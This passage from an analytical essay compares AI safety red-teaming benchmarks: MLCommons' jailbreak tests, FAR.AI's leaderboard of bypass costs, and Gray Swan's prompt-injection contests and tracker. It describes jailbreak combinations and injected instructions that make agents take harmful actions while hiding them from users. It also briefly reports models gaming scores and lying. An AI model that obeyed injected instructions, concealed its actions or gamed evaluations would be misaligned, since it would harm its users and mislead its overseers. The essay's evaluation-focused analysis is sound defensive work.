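| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

Under attack, the models failed about equally often on both subjects, although the gap alone makes safeguards for sexual content look far stronger. The first figure in the table, 1.56%, also rests on very little data, since it represents three unsafe answers out of 192 (24 requests to each of eight models).

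Three of the larger models gave *fewer* unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether the models recognised the attacks, whether they failed to understand the altered requests, or whether the judge missed harmful content in an unusual format.

The judge is the benchmark's weakest part. On answers that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. These rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of answers even if all of them were safe, and the overall figure under attack was 18.65%. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than typical ones, many of which must have been plain refusals, so readers can't work out how often the judge was wrong in the benchmark itself. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe-answer rates as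 precise, but consider the judge stable enough for relative grades.

MLCommons gave developers 14 days' notice of the results. They could have declined publication only if a model's licence or terms prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI ranks models by how much it would cost an attacker to find a universal bypass. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. For its first ranking, in July 2026, FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four companies through their developer interfaces. None of these models appears in MLCommons' version 1.0, because all four are closed and version 1.0 covered only open-weight models.

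FAR.AI collected 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. It divided 360 harmful goals equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical requests with little or no legitimate use, which outside experts reviewed, and the other half openly stated a harmful aim.

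FAR.AI dropped weak combinations early because running every combination on every goal would have taken too many resources. It decided which ones to drop separately for each model and domain.

| Stage | Goals in the domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

FAR.AI calls a method universal if it reaches the final threshold of 75% in at least one domain. The quick first stage probably discards few such methods, because one that works on 75% of goals has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight.

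| Model | Universal bypasses, random search | Universal bypasses, expert-guided | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the two counts and reports 448 "distinct" universal bypasses for Grok. Many are probably variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues correct for near-duplicates in their more careful cost estimates, because ten versions of one method expose a model less than ten unrelated methods do.

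#### What the costs mean

The $58 figure is the amount FAR.AI spent on random search against Grok, divided by the number of universal bypasses it found. An attacker needs only one bypass, but also has to be sure that it works reliably. For cybersecurity bypasses of Grok alone, the published figures range from $24 to $954, depending on the calculation.

| Calculation | Cost for Grok 4.5, cyber |
|---|---|
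| Total spending divided by bypasses found | $24 |
| An attacker who screens each method on 8 goals, then confirms the promising ones | $206 |
| An attacker who runs the full test on every method | $954 |

Timm and colleagues get the same ranking of the four models when they vary their assumptions, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the prices. The prices also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

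The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound. If 0.3% of the combinations were universal bypasses, 1,000 random draws would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.997^1,000), so finding none suggests that they are rarer than that. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so the same 67 techniques could still produce hundreds of thousands of universal bypasses.

FAR.AI's automated judge also makes the threshold stricter than it looks. People labelled 600 answers, and the judge matched 89.0% of their labels after a second review of the disagreements. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of successes. If it missed that share for every method, a method would have to work on about 98% of goals to reach a measured success rate of 75%.

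In biology, the judge missed a third of real successes, so at that rate even a perfect method would score only 67% on average. The error must vary by method, because FAR.AI still found ten universal biology bypasses in the older Grok 4.3. It found none in Grok 4.5. Strong filters may explain that result more than the judge's errors do, because all four companies' systems blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests before the model answered.

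FAR.AI overstated its results for Grok when it announced them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in "every domain we tested", but the technical account reports no universal biology bypass of Grok 4.5 by either random search or the expert.

The leaderboard also doesn't measure how often each system blocks harmless requests. Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked every plain harmful request before the model answered, which is an excellent result if they let legitimate chemistry and security questions through. But a company could get the same score by blocking every question on those subjects. Maple and colleagues similarly note that a system that does nothing would be trivially safe on their own benchmark.

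#### The Minimal Standard, and FAR.AI's own position

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the ranking. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered combination of the 67 techniques reliably gets dangerous help from the model. FAR.AI argues that any frontier developer can do this with publicly described defences that competitors already use. Failing the standard is strong evidence of neglect. A model that meets it resists one set of common attacks but may still be vulnerable to others.

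FAR.AI also does red-teaming for leading AI companies. Timm and colleagues don't name a funder or say whether any of the four ranked developers is a client. Readers should be able to check whether the two companies that did well pay FAR.AI and the two that did badly don't. The ranking has some protection against bias because FAR.AI ran the same attacks on every model and published its thresholds and error rates.

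FAR.AI sent frontier companies an unredacted copy before publication so that they could correct factual errors and improve their safeguards. Timm and colleagues don't say how long the companies had.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol passed

FAR.AI found no universal bypass of GPT-5.6 Sol, although AISI had found several in cybersecurity during the rounds of testing before the model's launch. The two teams tested in very different ways, so the results don't contradict each other.

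FAR.AI fixed its 1,500 combinations in advance and excluded what it calls dynamic attacks, in which the attacker adjusts each attempt based on the previous response. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that dynamic attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress, but found them too expensive to run across so many goals. AISI's experts could adapt to each failure and read the safety monitor's reasoning, which FAR.AI couldn't see.

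The two teams may have tested different systems too. FAR.AI tested the public version in the week of July 13, after OpenAI had worked to block the bypasses AISI reported. AISI expected similar ones to remain, so those repairs probably don't explain the whole difference in results. The teams also defined "universal" differently. AISI's usual definition sets no fixed percentage, so a method that worked on 60% of requests might meet AISI's definition but not FAR.AI's.

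Nobody has measured how much each difference contributed. AISI could give FAR.AI one of its bypasses to run on the 72 cyber goals, using the public version of the model. If the bypass scored above 75%, the definition couldn't be the explanation, and FAR.AI's search must have missed it.

A pass on the leaderboard means that FAR.AI's fixed attacks, used without inside information, didn't reach its threshold on a particular version of the model. This is useful because many would-be attackers will try easy public methods and give up if those fail. But a pass is weak evidence of how the model would hold up against an expert with several days to spend. A buyer who needs protection against such experts should ask for results from testers who adapt their attacks.

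### Gray Swan's contests and tracker

Public contests are one way to measure how well AI systems resist attackers who adapt. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers look for new methods and tailor them to each target. Gray Swan ran the contest it describes, and AISI and several AI companies sponsored it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

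Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models. The contest tested prompt injection through instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The victim is the person using the agent, unlike in the bypasses that MLCommons and FAR.AI study. To win, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without revealing it to the user in its final message. Software checked the action in most of the 41 scenarios, and a language model scored the message.

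Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, so the 8,648 successes were 3.2% of 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of 67,634 submissions. In another contest, Gray Swan counted an attack only if it worked in every test case, and about 7% of submissions succeeded. Because that rule was stricter, the lower rate doesn't show that the targets were more secure.

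Two accurate figures for the same results can differ widely. For earlier results from the same platform, the summary of a talk by Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gives both an attack success rate of 100% and a rate of one violation in every 25 chats. Presumably the attackers eventually broke every agent, but most individual chats produced no violation.

Contests also give the tester less control over how much effort goes into attacking each model. Participants chose their own targets, and a small number of skilled people probably had a large influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues reduced bias in the choice of targets by giving the models random code names that differed for each participant. Most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers.

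The settings also differed between models. Gray Swan switched off step-by-step reasoning in most models but left it on in three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Timm and colleagues find that more reasoning generally makes models harder to bypass, so leaving it on probably doesn't explain Gemini's poor result.

#### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks, which cover prompt injection and other misbehaviour, such as gaming a score instead of doing the task. iAfrica reports how often prompt injection compromised each model within 15 attacks. The rate was lowest for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 2.3%, and highest for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

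These rates look similar to those from the contest, but the contest counted single attempts. The table converts between the two, on the rough assumption that attempts are independent.

| Model and test | Per attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, contest | **0.5%** | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, contest | **8.5%** | 74% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, tracker | 0.16% | **2.3%** |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, tracker | 17% | **94.3%** |

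The published figures are in bold. The converted figures suggest a much larger difference in resistance between Google's older and newer models than the published 8.5% and 2.3%, which make the newer model look less than four times as resistant. Even the converted figures aren't a fair comparison, because the scenarios and attackers may have differed.

Google's rank also depends on the test. Its models came last in the contest, third of four on FAR.AI's leaderboard, and first for prompt injection on the tracker. These were three different models, and resisting hidden instructions in an email is a different task from refusing to help a user make a weapon. A single overall safety rank for Google would hide these differences.

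Gray Swan has closer ties to the industry than FAR.AI has disclosed. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance among the labs it serves. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with NVIDIA, whose model still ranked worst for prompt injection.

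### Sharing attacks without spoiling the test

No team knows every attack, so teams that pool theirs can test more thoroughly. MLCommons accepts attacks from outsiders, and CAISI and AISI receive the full data from Gray Swan's contest. Pooling is especially useful when one team has broken a robust model. CAISI reports that attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but that the reverse wasn't true. A team that develops its attacks against less robust models may therefore test robust ones too easily without realising it.

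A developer that receives the attacks used in a test can train its model to resist those exact examples. Gray Swan gives participating companies the successful attacks on their own models and on open-weight models. This helps them repair weaknesses, but it spoils those attacks as a test and gives these companies an advantage over competitors that don't receive them. Gray Swan hopes to hold a new contest every quarter, with new scenarios and current models, which should reduce the advantage.

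Testers can also hold back part of the test. The three organisations do this in different ways.

| Organisation | What it has published | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| MLCommons, version 1.0 | Overall results per model, pooled results per subject, the scoring rules | The attacks, the altered requests and the judge's configuration |
| FAR.AI | Results per model and domain, the method, shortened examples | Operational details and some attacks |
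| Gray Swan, 2026 contest | The testing software and 95 attacks on an open-weight model, Qwen | Most of a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks |

Gray Swan chose the 95 public attacks because they hadn't worked on any closed model. That makes them safer to release but much less useful for testing closed models. Researchers can ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark. MLCommons took its 264 plain requests from a public practice set of about 12,000, so a developer could already have trained on them. MLCommons plans to switch to a private set.

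FAR.AI wants developers to defend against all 67 techniques, so a company that trains on the test and learns to block every combination of them has made a real improvement. Training on the test is cheating if the company learns to block only the 1,500 combinations used in July, which would improve its score and little else. FAR.AI can check which has happened by testing new combinations, since it has used only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

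Held-back tests are hard to keep secret with hosted models, because the tester has to send the attacks to the developer's servers. The developer may log them, so the set is fully secret only until its first use. Maple and colleagues left closed models out of version 1.0 partly for this reason. They also worried that some companies' terms might forbid the tests. A tester who wants to include hosted models needs fresh attacks for each round, or an agreement that the developer won't keep the old ones.

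MLCommons keeps its attacks, answers and scoring records so that authorised reviewers can check its results, and one of its member organisations has already reviewed the attack code. Two red teams could go further by each keeping a private set of attacks and also running the same small public set on the same version of a model. Suppose their attacks succeed 12% and 13% of the time on the public set, but 15% and 40% on their private sets. The similar public results suggest that the teams count attempts and judge success in much the same way, so the second team probably has stronger attacks or harder goals. If the public results were 12% and 35%, the teams would have to find out why before comparing anything else.
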